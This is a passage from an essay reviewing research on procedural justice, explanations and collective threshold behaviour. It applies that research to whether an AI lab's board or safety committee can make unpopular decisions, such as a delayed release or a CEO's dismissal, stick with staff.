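Evidence about what people do is more useful, and a failed reform in New Jersey provided some. In the 1980s the state tried to relieve its courts by sending car-accident claims of up to $15,000 to arbitration. The hearings were mandatory, but either side could reject the result. Cases took longer to end, contrary to what officials expected, because people who would once have settled privately now went to a hearing. MacCoun, who helped to evaluate the scheme, reports that the share of cases ending in private settlement fell from 92 to 45 per cent. Litigants most often said they wanted to "tell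 my side of the story", and rated this above winning or saving money. Hearings were quick and cheap, though, so the scheme doesn't show how much time or money people would have given up to get one.

Lind and three colleagues studied a similar choice in 1993, using cases from federal courts in nine states where litigants could refuse an arbitrator's award and go to trial. Acceptance was more strongly associated with the perceived fairness of the procedure (.47) than with the size of the award (.20), measured on a common scale with each figure adjusted for the other factor. MacCoun also reports that litigants in very high-stakes federal arbitration judged fairness much as people with small claims did, and that lawyers in the New Jersey cases gave more weight to how they were treated than to the money.

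These results count against the view that only money matters, but the comparison may exaggerate the importance of fairness. The researchers measured the award in dollars, whereas litigants probably compare it with what they had hoped for. Someone who expected $100,000 and got $50,000 might reject the award out of disappointment and also describe the hearing as unfair. The researchers would then attribute some of the effect of disappointment to fairness.

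Paternoster and colleagues studied a much harsher setting, arrests for domestic assault in Milwaukee. In 1987 and 1988, police there followed a random assignment in less serious cases. They warned and released some suspects, held others under arrest for an average of three hours, and held a third group for an average of eleven. Researchers interviewed the arrested suspects straight after booking. Paternoster and colleagues later compared 346 men who had received warnings with 479 arrested men who had answered enough of the questions. They scored how fair each arrest seemed to the suspect from his answers about whether the police had listened to him, whether they had treated his account and the victim's alike, and whether he had expected to be arrested.

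Arrested men who thought the police had treated them unfairly were later reported for more assaults than men who had only received a warning. Arrested men who gave the police the highest fairness scores were reported about as often as the warned men, so fair treatment appeared to cancel out the harmful effect of arrest. For an otherwise average suspect, the chance of being reported again within a year was about 13 percentage points lower at the highest fairness score than at the lowest.

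The men rated their treatment before anyone knew whether they would reoffend, so their later behaviour cannot have influenced the ratings. But only the decision to arrest was random, not how fairly the police treated each man. A suspect who stayed calm may have been treated more fairly and also have been less likely to attack his partner again. Paternoster and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and a third of the arrested men are missing from the analysis because they answered too few questions. Fair treatment may also have helped less when the police held a man for longer, though the evidence was inconclusive. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, examine how outcome and process combine in this way.

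Walters and Bolger (2018), in *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law*, combined 64 studies of police, courts and other legal authorities. The average correlation between perceived fairness and legitimacy was .47, but legitimacy correlated with compliance at only .14, and fairness with compliance at .10. Squaring these correlations shows that fairness and legitimacy share about 22 per cent of their variation, legitimacy and compliance about 2 per cent, and fairness and compliance about 1 per cent. People who think an authority is fair tend to think it is legitimate, but neither belief predicts well who will obey the law.

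When Walters and Bolger looked only at studies that followed people over time, they found no reliable direct link from fairness to compliance, though the links from fairness to legitimacy and from legitimacy to compliance remained. These results are much less impressive than those from arbitration, perhaps because obeying the law in general depends on upbringing, opportunity and many other things, while accepting an arbitration award is a response to one decision by one authority. A lab's board mostly needs people to go along with a particular decision, so the arbitration studies are closer to its problem, even though there are far fewer of them.

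### Does fair treatment cause acceptance?

The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep made the main objection in the *Annual Review of Law and Social Science* (2017). They agreed that people who feel fairly treated tend to see the police as legitimate and to obey the law, but argued that nobody had established that changing how officers behave would change either of those things. In a later article, *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (2020), they said their deeper point was that history, culture, community and family shape people's views of the police over a lifetime, so one polite encounter is unlikely to alter them much. Critics, they said, had mistaken this for a complaint about missing experiments.

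Causation might also run the other way. *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory* (Trinkner et al., 2019) notes that people who already regard the police as legitimate may be more inclined to see police conduct as fair, or that people who obey the law may see the police as both fairer and more legitimate. Walters had found some evidence for the first explanation in young men with long records of delinquency. Their belief in legitimacy at 18 predicted how fair they thought the authorities were at 19, but their perceptions of fairness at 18 did not predict legitimacy a year later. The same dispute arose over unpopular rulings by the US Supreme Court, and *Institutional Legitimacy and Procedural Justice* concluded that neither side had conclusive evidence about what caused what.

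If people judge a procedure fair only when they already see the authority behind it as legitimate, a lab board cannot create legitimacy by running a good hearing during a crisis. Staff who already trusted the directors would see the hearing as fair, and those who distrusted them would see it as a show.

The most direct way to test the causal claim is to change how authorities behave and observe the effect. Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, did this at 120 high-crime street segments in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned half the segments to officers with five days of procedural justice training and half to officers without it. The trial involved 28 officers and ran for nine months in each city. Observers who did not know which officers had been trained rode along and recorded 508 interactions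 with members of the public.

The training led officers to give people more of a say, show disrespect less often and make over 60 per cent fewer arrests than the other officers. During the trial, recorded crime was 14 per cent lower at the trained officers' locations than at the comparison sites. Residents of the trained officers' locations were also less likely to think that the police harassed people or used too much force, but they did not rate the police as significantly fairer or more legitimate. Weisburd and colleagues concluded that their results did not support the standard theory, in which fair treatment works by increasing legitimacy.

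This result counts seriously against the theory but does not refute it. The trained officers provided only about half to three-fifths of the policing at their locations, so many residents will have dealt with other officers. The researchers surveyed people who lived on these streets, some of whom may never have met a trained officer. The trial was also too small to detect minor changes in opinion reliably. The drop in crime is hard to interpret too. It did not show up clearly in calls from the public, and officers who make fewer arrests may also record fewer crimes. Weisburd and colleagues doubt this explanation, because the drop was larger than average in Cambridge, where officers made few arrests of any kind.

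Swedish political scientists tested the idea on decisions that affect a whole group at once, which is closer to the position of a lab's staff. They pointed out that researchers often treat two separate steps as one. The procedure affects how fair people think the decision was, and this perceived fairness affects whether they accept it. The effect of the procedure on acceptance depends on both steps. If holding a hearing raised fairness ratings by one point on a seven-point scale, and each extra point of fairness raised acceptance by half a point, the hearing would raise acceptance by only half a point.

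The team ran 27 experiments, mostly with high-school students. In some, participants read about a policy decision, such as a ban on religious symbols in schools. In others, real school classes received an average of about $290 and decided whether to donate it to Doctors Without Borders or spend it on a celebration. The researchers varied how the decision was made and recorded whether each participant got the result they wanted. The result consistently affected acceptance about twice as much as the procedure did, even when a direct vote was compared with a decision by experts or representatives. Participants who got the result they wanted also rated the procedure as fairer in 25 of the 27 experiments. In a further experiment with 1,001 Swedish adults, about a local ban on begging, getting the preferred outcome had a large effect on acceptance, while whether voters or politicians made the decision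 had no clear effect.

These findings support the view that outcomes matter more than process, but not that process adds almost nothing. An effect half as large as that of winning could still decide a close case. Most of the experiments compared different ways of governing, such as referendums and expert decisions. Only a few varied how well or fairly the authority ran a given procedure, which is the kind of choice a board faces when deciding whether to hear a chief executive before dismissing him. Students who lost a class party also had much less at stake than engineers who might lose a share sale. The researchers suggested that fair procedures might build trust over the long term even if they do little for any one decision.

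Esaiasson, a political scientist at the University of Gothenburg, has studied how politicians can make an unwelcome policy more acceptable. A survey experiment and a case study indicated that listening to citizens and explaining the decision helped more than following majority opinion. But they helped only if citizens believed the politicians had really paid attention, and people who lost out were reluctant to believe it. The people a board most needs to persuade may therefore be the least likely to believe it has listened.

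Tyler defended the theory in a reply to Nagin and Telep. He argued that large literatures in social psychology and management make it plausible that police can earn legitimacy by treating people fairly. Nagin and Telep responded that he seemed to agree with them about the shortage of evidence from policing, and that they mainly disagreed with him about what to tell policy-makers. MacCoun had earlier defended the research as a whole, arguing that laboratory experiments can establish cause and effect, field studies can show whether the same pattern appears in real life, and the two kinds of evidence largely agree.

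More recent experiments give the theory some support. *Procedural justice theory and the black box of causality*, a thesis that draws on a randomised trial in Scotland and several online experiments, concludes that procedural justice is central to how people respond to the police. But many such experiments ask participants to react to a written story, and *Evaluating the causal mechanisms from procedural justice to police legitimacy and compliance* cautions that these stories may affect people in ways the researchers did not intend. If an officer in a story is polite, for example, readers may also assume that the suspect has done nothing serious.

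On balance, there is good evidence that giving people a hearing makes them feel more fairly treated, at least if they did not already have another way to take part. It is less clear that a hearing changes what people do when they have a lot to lose. The arbitration studies are the best evidence that it does, but litigants in those studies were not randomly assigned to fair or unfair hearings.

### When a fair hearing pacifies people

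If people value a hearing even when it cannot change anything, an authority could offer hearings instead of better decisions. MacCoun warns that people's concern for voice and dignity has "troubling implications" because it leaves them open to manipulation and exploitation. He raises the possibility of "false consciousness", in which people accept arrangements that work against their interests. *The limits of procedural justice* argues that police tactics which win compliance need moral and legal scrutiny as well as evidence that they work.

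A lab's management could exploit this by inviting safety researchers to present their concerns about a model after privately settling on a release date. The researchers might object less because someone senior had listened to them. A board could do the same to a chief executive by holding a hearing after the directors had agreed how to vote. In both cases the process would look better to the people affected than it was. A lack of objections from staff is therefore poor evidence that a lab makes its safety decisions well.

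The Swedish results make the danger seem smaller, since the procedure did not easily win over people who disliked the outcome. MacCoun's worry and the hope that fair process will protect safety interventions both depend on procedure reconciling people to outcomes they dislike. If a hearing does little to reconcile staff to a delayed model, it will also do little to reconcile them to a reckless release. The two cases differ somewhat, though, because staff who own shares may gain from the release and need little pacifying, while the delay costs them money.

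### From the courtroom to the lab

Courts can enforce their decisions. A defendant who believes his trial was a farce will still go to prison, so a decision can last even if the loser doesn't accept it as legitimate, provided the authority has enough force. A board lacks that force. It can dismiss employees or withhold future rewards, but the threat of dismissal does little to deter someone who already has a better offer.

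Litigants usually can't leave the legal system, whereas lab staff can resign. MacCoun notes that people with strong bargaining power often prefer to keep decision control, by negotiating or by choosing a process that does not bind them. This suggests that process control may satisfy people partly because they have no realistic hope of controlling the result. OpenAI's employees had that hope once nearly all of them had threatened to join Microsoft. They were then negotiating, and a chance to present their views to the directors would have been worth much less to them than the directors' resignations.

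The arbitration studies come closest to the situation at OpenAI because litigants could refuse the award, and perceived fairness still predicted whether they accepted it. But refusing meant a slow, expensive trial that might go badly, while OpenAI's employees had an immediate offer from Microsoft that let them keep working with the same colleagues. The employees could also threaten the whole company by acting together, whereas a litigant's refusal affected only one case.

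The research also mostly concerns people who were the subject of a decision. When a board removes a chief executive, he is the one with a case to present, and the staff are watching. Cropanzano and colleagues point out that people often react collectively to the unjust treatment of someone else, so a hearing for the chief executive could still matter to employees. But they will only know about it if someone tells them, and his account may be very different from the board's. A hearing that satisfied Altman would not necessarily have satisfied the engineers, who had their own jobs and shares to consider.

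*Procedural Justice* (1996) examined how chief executives saw a regulator's enforcement process and whether their organisations' compliance changed. Compliance improved more where chief executives felt they had some control over the process, and no other aspect of fairness the study measured was significantly associated with a change. If lab executives respond similarly, a board may gain more by giving them real influence over how it examines the evidence than by only being polite and consistent. But the chief executives in the study were dealing with a regulator they could not remove, while a lab's chief executive may be able to get the board replaced.

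## What explanations change: evidence from workplaces

Employers often make decisions in private and then announce them, which leaves staff with little to judge a decision by except what management tells them. In *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?*, a review of about two decades of research, Bobocel and Zdaniuk (2005) note that a leader's explanation may be the main basis on which employees decide whether something was fair, and sometimes the only one. A board may have good reasons for not consulting staff before it removes an executive, but it still controls what it tells them afterwards.

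### A pay cut at three factories

The best-known field study of explanations is Greenberg (1990), *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*. An American maker of small mechanical parts had lost two large contracts and decided to cut pay by 15 per cent for ten weeks at two of its plants instead of laying anyone off. Greenberg compared two ways of announcing the cut and chose at random which plant would hear each one.

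At Plant A, the company's president held a meeting of about 90 minutes and told staff that everyone at the plant, including the president, would take the cut, and that nobody would lose their job or benefits. The president showed cash-flow charts that indicated the problem was temporary, and spent about an hour answering questions and expressing regret. At Plant B, a vice-president held a 15-minute meeting. The vice-president named the lost contracts as the cause and said the cut would last ten weeks, but showed no figures, did not apologise, and offered to answer only one or two questions before leaving to catch a plane. Plant C had lost no work, so its staff kept their full pay.

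| | Plant A: full explanation | Plant B: short explanation | Plant C: no pay cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at the start of the study | 64 | 53 | 66 |
| Stock missing during the cut | 5.7% | 8.9% | 3.7% |
| Resignations during the cut | 1 | 12 | 0 |

Greenberg estimated theft from the share of tools and supplies that the company could not account for. Theft rates at the three plants were similar before the cut and again after it ended. The 12 people who left Plant B made up 23 per cent of those working there when the cut began. On a scale from 20 to 90, the remaining workers at Plant B rated the fairness of their pay at 57 before the cut and 40 during it. Ratings at Plant A, where workers lost the same share of their income, fell only from 61 to 60. The Plant B ratings leave out everyone who resigned, so they may understate how unfair the cut seemed there.

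The main weakness is that only one plant heard each explanation. With only two plants, random assignment does not rule out that Plant B's workers were already more inclined to steal or quit. Greenberg found that the plants had similar workforces and similar local unemployment, and he learned of no unusual events in informal interviews. But the 12 resignations at one small plant may not have been independent, since people who leave can encourage their friends to follow. The announcements also differed in length, evidence, expressions of regret and the speaker's seniority, so nobody can tell whether the charts or the apologies made the difference.

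Greenberg's later laboratory experiment addresses part of this problem. He paid 102 students fairly or unfairly for a clerical task, and separately varied how sound the basis for their pay was and how considerately the experimenter treated them. Brockner and Wiesenfeld report that the students stole most when both their pay and their treatment were unfair. This makes it more plausible that the announcements caused the difference between the factories, although students who take small sums from an experimenter risk much less than workers who steal from their employer.

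The pay cut lasted the full ten weeks at both plants. Workers at Plant B thought it was unfair, and some stole or left, but they did not get management to reverse it. Although the cut was not a safety intervention, it counts against the necessity claim because it shows that a decision can last even when the people subject to it think it is unfair. The bargaining claim and the view that only money and power matter both predicted this result, because the workers had no union and probably little leverage.

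The resignations are harder to explain by money alone. Both groups had lost 15 per cent of their pay in similar job markets, so about the same proportion should have left each plant. If the explanation accounts for even part of the gap in resignations, it affected how willing people were to leave, and a threat to quit a lab depends on that willingness. A factory can replace 12 machine operators fairly quickly, but a lab about to lose a quarter of its researchers might well give way.

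Greenberg called explanation a "totally free" way of reducing theft, but it would be riskier for a lab. The president at Plant A could show workers the accounts at little risk, while a board explaining why it distrusts an executive may have to expose its sources, and a safety committee may have to describe a dangerous capability.

### Two smoking bans

A smoking ban resembles a safety restriction more closely than a pay cut does. Management introduces it at least partly to prevent harm, and it mostly burdens a minority who would rather carry on as before. If a lab holds back a model, that minority might be the team that built it, while researchers on other projects lose little.

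Greenberg (1994), in *Using Socially Fair Treatment to Promote Acceptance of a Work-Site Smoking Ban*, studied how 732 clerical workers reacted to the announcement of a smoking ban. Some heard a thorough explanation of why the ban was necessary, and others heard a less thorough one. The speakers also varied in how much concern they showed for the ban's effect on people personally. Thorough information and personal concern each made workers more willing to accept the ban, and acceptance was highest when workers received both. Heavy smokers accepted the ban least, but a thorough and considerate announcement raised their acceptance the most. Non-smokers accepted it equally however the speaker presented it.

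Yet non-smokers agreed with smokers that the thorough, considerate announcement was fairer. People with nothing to lose can evidently see that a process is poor without opposing the decision. A lab that surveyed all its staff after a delayed release could therefore overestimate or underestimate resistance, because most of those who criticised the process might not intend to resist, while a small group with a lot at stake might be close to leaving.

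The workers filled in their questionnaires immediately after the announcement. *Looking Ahead in Times of Uncertainty* (Rodell and Colquitt, 2009) measured acceptance with an index that combined the perceived fairness of the smoking ban with commitment to the company and intentions to comply and to stay. The index shows what people thought they would do, before they had spent a day without cigarettes or talked the ban over with colleagues.

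Rodell and Colquitt studied a later ban over a longer period, at a hospital in the south-eastern United States. They surveyed employees three weeks before the ban began and again three months after. To avoid relying entirely on self-reports, they asked a relative or close friend of each employee how much the employee supported the ban. Employees whose supervisors had treated them respectfully supported it more. After allowing for respect and several other factors, the researchers found no reliable link between support and either the quality of the supervisor's explanation or the fairness of the procedure.

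This is weak evidence against explanations, though it seems to contradict the earlier study. Only 11 per cent of employees answered the first survey, and just 113 people had complete data. Their ratings of explanation and respect correlated at .71, which makes the two very hard to separate in such a small group. On its own, explanation correlated with support at .41, not far below the .51 for respect. Employees also hardly needed to be told why a hospital would ban smoking, and they had already received memos and e-mails about it. An explanation probably matters more when people can't guess the reason, as with the dismissal of a successful chief executive.

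The hospital's administrators decided on the ban, but department supervisors enforced it, and employees judged it largely by what they thought of those supervisors. People who already regarded their supervisor as fair expected fair treatment over the ban and later reported receiving it. Staff therefore judge an explanation partly by the reputation of whoever gives it. Outside directors usually lack such a reputation, which is another reason OpenAI's directors needed Murati to vouch for them.

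Employees who found the ban very unsettling relied less on reputation and more on what they expected of this particular event, possibly because people pay closer attention when they do not know what will happen next. If the same is true at labs, an unknown board has a better chance than usual of making a good impression during a crisis, and a popular board has less protection if it handles an announcement badly.

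### Excuses, justifications and empty apologies

Bobocel and Zdaniuk define an excuse as an explanation in which someone admits that an event is bad but denies responsibility for it. An excuse in this sense can be honest. Someone who gives a justification accepts responsibility but argues that the decision was less bad than it looks or served a higher purpose. Someone who apologizes accepts responsibility without trying to make the decision look better.

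A safety committee that held back a model for eight weeks could tell staff that it had no choice, because the model had failed a test that the company's published policy requires models to pass before release. The researchers would call this an excuse. The committee could instead give a justification by saying that it chose to delay because the risk to the public outweighed the lost revenue.

Shaw, Wild and Colquitt (2003) combined 54 samples in *To justify or excuse?* and found that explanations strongly affected how fair people thought a decision was and whether they cooperated, retaliated or withdrew. Explanations helped more after bad outcomes than after good ones, and excuses helped more than justifications. PLANSPONSOR's *Employees Prefer Excuses Over Justifications*, a trade-press report, reported that retaliation fell by about 43 per cent when management adequately explained an unpleasant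 decision. But the researchers counted complaints, anger, blame and stress as retaliation, along with theft, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people would stop threatening to resign.

According to PLANSPONSOR, Shaw attributed the advantage of excuses over justifications to the comparisons people make before they blame anyone. Decision-makers who give a good excuse show that nothing else was feasible, while those who give a justification admit they had a choice and ask people to agree that the goal justified it. An engineer who thinks the lab exaggerates the risks of its models may accept that a written policy left the committee no choice, but will probably reject an argument about public safety.

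Many safety interventions are hard to excuse in this way. Directors who vote to dismiss a chief executive could have voted otherwise, and a safety committee with any discretion could have released the model. They can honestly say they had no choice only if some rule or fact bound them. Otherwise they must offer a justification, which the research suggests will persuade fewer people.

Excuses can also make a leader look weaker. Bobocel and Zdaniuk describe an experiment in which participants imagined that a manager had refused their request. When the manager shifted responsibility to others, participants found the manager friendlier and more likeable but weaker as a leader. A board could have the same problem if it kept telling staff that policy had left it no choice, since it also needs them to believe that it is in charge.

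Excuses do not always work best either. In a study of how companies answered complaints, customers responded better to apologies and justifications than to excuses. The researchers had expected this, reasoning that people who complain have already decided whom to blame and so have little patience with a denial of responsibility. Bobocel and Zdaniuk build on this idea and suggest that an excuse may help most while people are still deciding whether anyone is at fault, and an apology once they have decided. They had not tested this, but if they are right, a board that stays silent for two days may find that the explanation it prepared for the first day no longer suits its audience.

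A poor explanation can be worse than none. In one experiment that Bobocel and Zdaniuk review, people who heard an inadequate excuse for a diversity policy thought it less fair than people who heard no explanation. In another, participants thought bad news was less fair and more manipulative when it came with an uninformative polite message or apology than when it came alone. These results limit what a lab can learn from the hospital study. Respectful treatment may be enough when everybody knows the reasons for a decision, but when they don't, it can look like manipulation.

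Who delivers the news also seems to matter. Bobocel and Zdaniuk cite a study of employees who kept their jobs after layoffs at their company. Those who first heard about the layoffs from their own manager thought the process was fairer than those who heard from another source, such as the official announcement. The difference was especially large among employees who had reported a good relationship with their manager 15 months earlier. The managers may simply have told people more, or told them more kindly. OpenAI's staff learned of Altman's dismissal from a public statement.

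Employees also check an explanation with each other. When a hospital gave its nurses more authority, they were more likely to believe management's reasons if they trusted management and if their co-workers also believed the reasons. A board's explanation therefore has to hold up when colleagues discuss it, and some of them may know more about the subject than the directors. The evidence is less clear on how quickly a board has to explain itself. In the study of complaints, customers were happier when they felt a company had replied quickly, but the actual number of days made no difference.

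### How large the effects are

*Justice at the Millennium, a Decade Later* (Colquitt, Scott and colleagues, 2013) is the largest synthesis of this research and combines 493 samples. The table gives average correlations, corrected for measurement error, between employees' views of fairness and several other measures. Distributive justice is the perceived fairness of the outcome itself. Helpful behaviour means useful things employees do beyond their formal duties, and harmful behaviour includes theft, sabotage and poor attendance.

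| | Trust in the organisation | Commitment to it | Helpful behaviour | Harmful behaviour | Job performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informational justice | .55 | .38 | .42 | −.29 | .16 |
| Interpersonal justice | .60 | .41 | .43 | −.24 | .16 |
| Procedural justice | .63 | .53 | .30 | −.28 | .24 |
| Distributive justice | .54 | .49 | .21 | −.26 | .26 |

Employees who think management explains its decisions well, a perception called informational justice, also tend to trust the organisation. The perception and the trust share about 30 per cent of their variation. The links with conduct are mostly weaker, as they were in the research on police and courts. Informational justice shares about 8 per cent of its variation with harmful behaviour and less than 3 per cent with job performance.

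Much of the apparent effect of explanations may come from other kinds of fairness. Colquitt and colleagues estimated how much each kind contributed to the quality of employees' relationship with their employer, holding the others constant. Interpersonal justice (.36) and procedural justice (.35) contributed most, and informational justice least (.11). Explanations can still help, since one good meeting can improve all three, as the president's probably did at Plant A. But a board that reaches a decision carelessly should not expect much benefit from an excellent memo explaining it.

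These correlations also don't measure how much a board would gain by explaining itself better. As in the research on police, some of the correlation probably arises because people who already trust an authority rate its explanations more highly. Most of the research concerns ordinary working life rather than a single crisis. Commitment, which the researchers define as an employee's desire to remain in the organisation, is closest to what a lab's board needs, but informational justice has the weakest link with it of the four.

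### Why process matters most to people who lose out

Averages across all employees can hide a strong effect on a few. Heavy smokers reacted to how the speaker presented the ban, while non-smokers did not. Brockner and Wiesenfeld found the same pattern across 45 samples, which included litigants, job applicants, relocated employees and workers who had survived layoffs. A fair process makes the most difference to people who get a bad outcome, and a bad outcome does the most damage when the process was unfair.

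One of their examples is a manufacturing plant that had frozen pay for a year. Half of the 173 employees studied attended workshops where they learned how management had reached the decision, that it had considered their concerns, and that the freeze applied to everyone. Among employees who did not attend, those hurt most by the freeze had much less trust in management and commitment to the company. Among those who did, trust and commitment were unrelated to hardship. The study also suggests that a late explanation can still help, at least if staff have not already overturned the decision.

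A simple equation captures the pattern:

Acceptance = a + bO + cP − dOP

Here O is outcome favourability, from 0 (very bad for this person) to 1 (very good), and P is the perceived fairness of the process, including the explanation, from 0 to 1. The constant a is how far someone accepts a very bad outcome from a very unfair process. The other three constants are positive. The last term, which multiplies O by P, is the interaction. Raising P from 0 to 1 increases acceptance by c − dO. This increase is c when the outcome is very bad, and it shrinks as the outcome improves.

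The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Acceptance runs from 0 to 10, with a = 2, b = 6, c = 4 and d = 3. A lab postpones a release for eight weeks. One engineer had planned to sell shares after the launch, so her O is 0.2. A researcher on another project barely notices the delay, so his O is 0.8. If the process is completely fair, the engineer's acceptance is 2 + (6 × 0.2) + (4 × 1) − (3 × 0.2 × 1) = 6.6.

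| | Unfair process (P = 0) | Fair process (P = 1) | Gain from fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer with much to lose (O = 0.2) | 3.2 | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Researcher with little to lose (O = 0.8) | 6.8 | 8.4 | 1.6 |

Fairness raises the engineer's acceptance of the delay more than twice as much as the researcher's, though the engineer's acceptance is always lower. Suppose she would sign a letter threatening to resign if her acceptance fell below 5. She then signs only if the process is unfair. If a rival offers her a good job, leaving becomes easier, and she signs unless her acceptance reaches 7. Even a perfectly fair process raises it only to 6.6, so she signs anyway.

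The interaction between outcomes and procedures shows that fairness can sway the people with the most to lose, who are also the most likely to resist. But the studies that Brockner and Wiesenfeld list varied outcomes and procedures, not what people could get by leaving, so the interaction cannot settle the argument between the bargaining claim and the view that only money and power matter. It doesn't show how far a good outside option raises the level of acceptance that a board needs, which may be the more important question at a lab.

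Several theories could explain the pattern, and Brockner and Wiesenfeld point out that all of them assume people look for reasons when something unexpected or bad happens. A researcher who gets the decision she wanted has no reason to ask how the committee reached it. In one experiment, 160 students did badly after the experimenters changed the rules. The angriest were those who would have done better under the old rules and had received no good explanation for the change.

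The instrumental explanation, that people value fair procedures because they expect better results from them over time, is less encouraging for labs. An engineer who expects to stay for ten years can hope to benefit later from a fair process, but someone who was planning to sell their shares and leave cannot expect that. Fairness may therefore do less for employees whose main loss is a single share sale.

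The evidence for the interaction is broad but less solid than 45 samples might suggest. Brockner and Wiesenfeld did not combine the results statistically because the studies measured such different things. They looked for the pattern on at least one main measure, which is a generous test. One study of employees disciplined by their supervisors tested 18 possible interactions and found five. A footnote lists five studies that found no interaction on their main measures and three that found the opposite interaction on some of theirs.

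They do show that a ceiling on the rating scale cannot explain most of the results. If people delighted with an outcome had already given top ratings, fairness would have had no room to raise them. But people who received a good outcome from an unfair process seldom gave ratings near the maximum.

A fair process can also make a bad outcome more damaging to a person's self-esteem. Brockner, Heuer and colleagues (2002), in *High procedural fairness heightens the effect of outcome favorability on self-evaluations*, argue that people can blame a bad result on an unfair process but tend to see it as a reflection on themselves if the process was fair. They asked 276 police officers about a recent encounter with a colleague. Self-esteem was higher after better outcomes only among officers who thought the colleague had treated them fairly. The effect was small, and the outcome, fairness and their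 interaction together accounted for 3 per cent of the variation in self-esteem.

A lab team may find it harder to dismiss the result when its model fails a careful, open review than when the model is rejected in a hasty vote. That should make the decision easier to defend to everyone else, but Brockner and colleagues warn that managers may not be able to keep employees' support and protect their self-esteem at the same time. A founder who has just lost his company may have strong reasons to insist that the process was unfair, even if it was fair.

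### Loyal staff and dismissed staff

In 1992, Joel Brockner, Tom Tyler and Rochelle Cooper-Schneider found that people who had been most committed to an institution beforehand reacted worst when they thought it had acted unfairly. People who see their work as just a job have less reason to feel betrayed. A board may therefore not be able to rely on its most loyal employees to forgive a decision they consider unfair.

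This finding is awkward for labs, which often recruit people who believe in a mission. Such people may be the most likely to accept a costly delay for safety, and the nurses' reactions suggest that trust would make them more willing to believe the reasons for it. But if they decide that the directors acted arbitrarily, their commitment could make them angrier than colleagues who came mainly for the salary. Some researchers may also be devoted to the founder or a small team rather than to the company's mission, and a board that acts in the name of the mission may offend them.

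A person whom a board removes must instead decide whether to fight the removal. In 2000, Allan Lind, Greenberg and two colleagues published a study of why some people who had recently lost their jobs claimed wrongful dismissal. Those who felt that their employer had treated them unfairly during the dismissal were more likely to pursue a claim. People whose employers had broken the law had more reason both to feel mistreated and to sue, so more considerate treatment alone would not have prevented every claim.

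A claim for wrongful dismissal directly challenges a decision, so it is more relevant to reversal than theft or low morale. But an ordinary worker usually brings one alone and waits months for a result, while the company carries on without them. A chief executive with the support of staff and investors can put pressure on a board much sooner, without going to court.

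## How objection turns into reversal

Most people who object to a decision at work never do anything that could undo it. The factory workers who heard only a short explanation for their pay cut resented it, and some resigned, but the cut went ahead. OpenAI's directors gave way in less than a week, although most of the staff who threatened to leave never left. Unlike the factory workers, OpenAI's employees had good jobs to go to, a way of acting together, and an employer that could not operate without them.

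### Leaving and protesting

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, the economist Hirschman (1970) described two ways people respond when an organisation is going wrong. They can leave without trying to fix it (exit), or speak up and try to change it (voice). Hirschman's use of "voice" includes protest after a decision, so it is broader than the way court researchers use the word, and "protest" is a clearer term for what he meant.

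Hirschman argued that leaving and protesting affect each other. Managers can ignore complaints from people who have nowhere else to go, but a credible threat to leave gives managers a reason to listen. Leaving can also weaken a protest, because the people who care most may go first. Loyalty may keep them in place long enough to protest. An engineer who quietly joins a rival the day after the board dismisses the chief executive hurts the lab, but puts little pressure on the board to reverse the decision.

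OpenAI's executives protested Altman's dismissal and threatened to quit over it. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the decision or resign, and said the executive team would quit if they did neither. The executives were willing to accept an explanation, which suggests that the directors' silence was a real grievance. But the executives may have offered that option only because they believed the directors had no good explanation.

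A handful of executives can agree on an ultimatum in one meeting, but hundreds of employees will find it harder, because anyone who is alone in threatening to resign mostly risks their own job.

### Thresholds

Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) showed how a group can overcome this problem or fail to. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does, the point at which joining begins to benefit them more than it harms them. Granovetter mostly used riots as his example, but he also applied the idea to strikes, where being one of only a few strikers is risky. He expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it.

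Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must riot before that person joins in. The thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would riot alone. Because two almost identical crowds can behave so differently, he warned that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

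The general rule is:

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

Here r(t) is the proportion of the group that has joined by time t, and F(x) is the proportion whose threshold is x or lower. If 60 per cent have joined, everyone with a threshold of 60 per cent or less will have joined by the next step. The process stops when a step adds nobody, which happens when F(r) = r.

Macy and Evtushenko, who later revised the model, credit Granovetter with shifting attention from a group's average interest to how interest varies within the group. In one of his calculations, the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25. No more than about six people join if the thresholds cluster closely around that average, but nearly everyone joins once the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2. A lab that measured only its staff's average anger could easily miss this difference.

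### An example with ten employees

Suppose a lab with ten employees has just dismissed its chief executive, and each employee will leave once a certain number of colleagues have committed to leaving. The lab could carry on without three employees but not without five. All the numbers are invented.

| Employee | Threshold with no job offer | Threshold with a job offer for everyone | Threshold with the job offer and an explanation that persuades C and D |
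|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| F | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| G | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| H | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| I | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| J | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| **Number who leave** | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| **Result** | The dismissal stands | The board reverses it | The dismissal stands |

Without a job offer, A leaves whatever anyone else does, and B follows. C and D would each need to see three colleagues leave first, so the departures stop at two. Then a rival offers everyone a job at the same pay. This makes leaving easier, so everyone except A, who already needed no one else to leave, now needs to see one fewer colleague go. A and B leave immediately, which is enough for C and D to follow. Four departures are enough for E and F, six for G and H, and eight for I and J.

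This happens only if people know what their colleagues intend. Staff at home over a weekend lack the complete information that Granovetter assumed everyone had. If C and D have both heard about A's plans but not B's, neither moves, even with the job offer. Once A and B sign a public letter, everyone can see both names. A letter that threatens resignation also lets people commit without first giving up their jobs.

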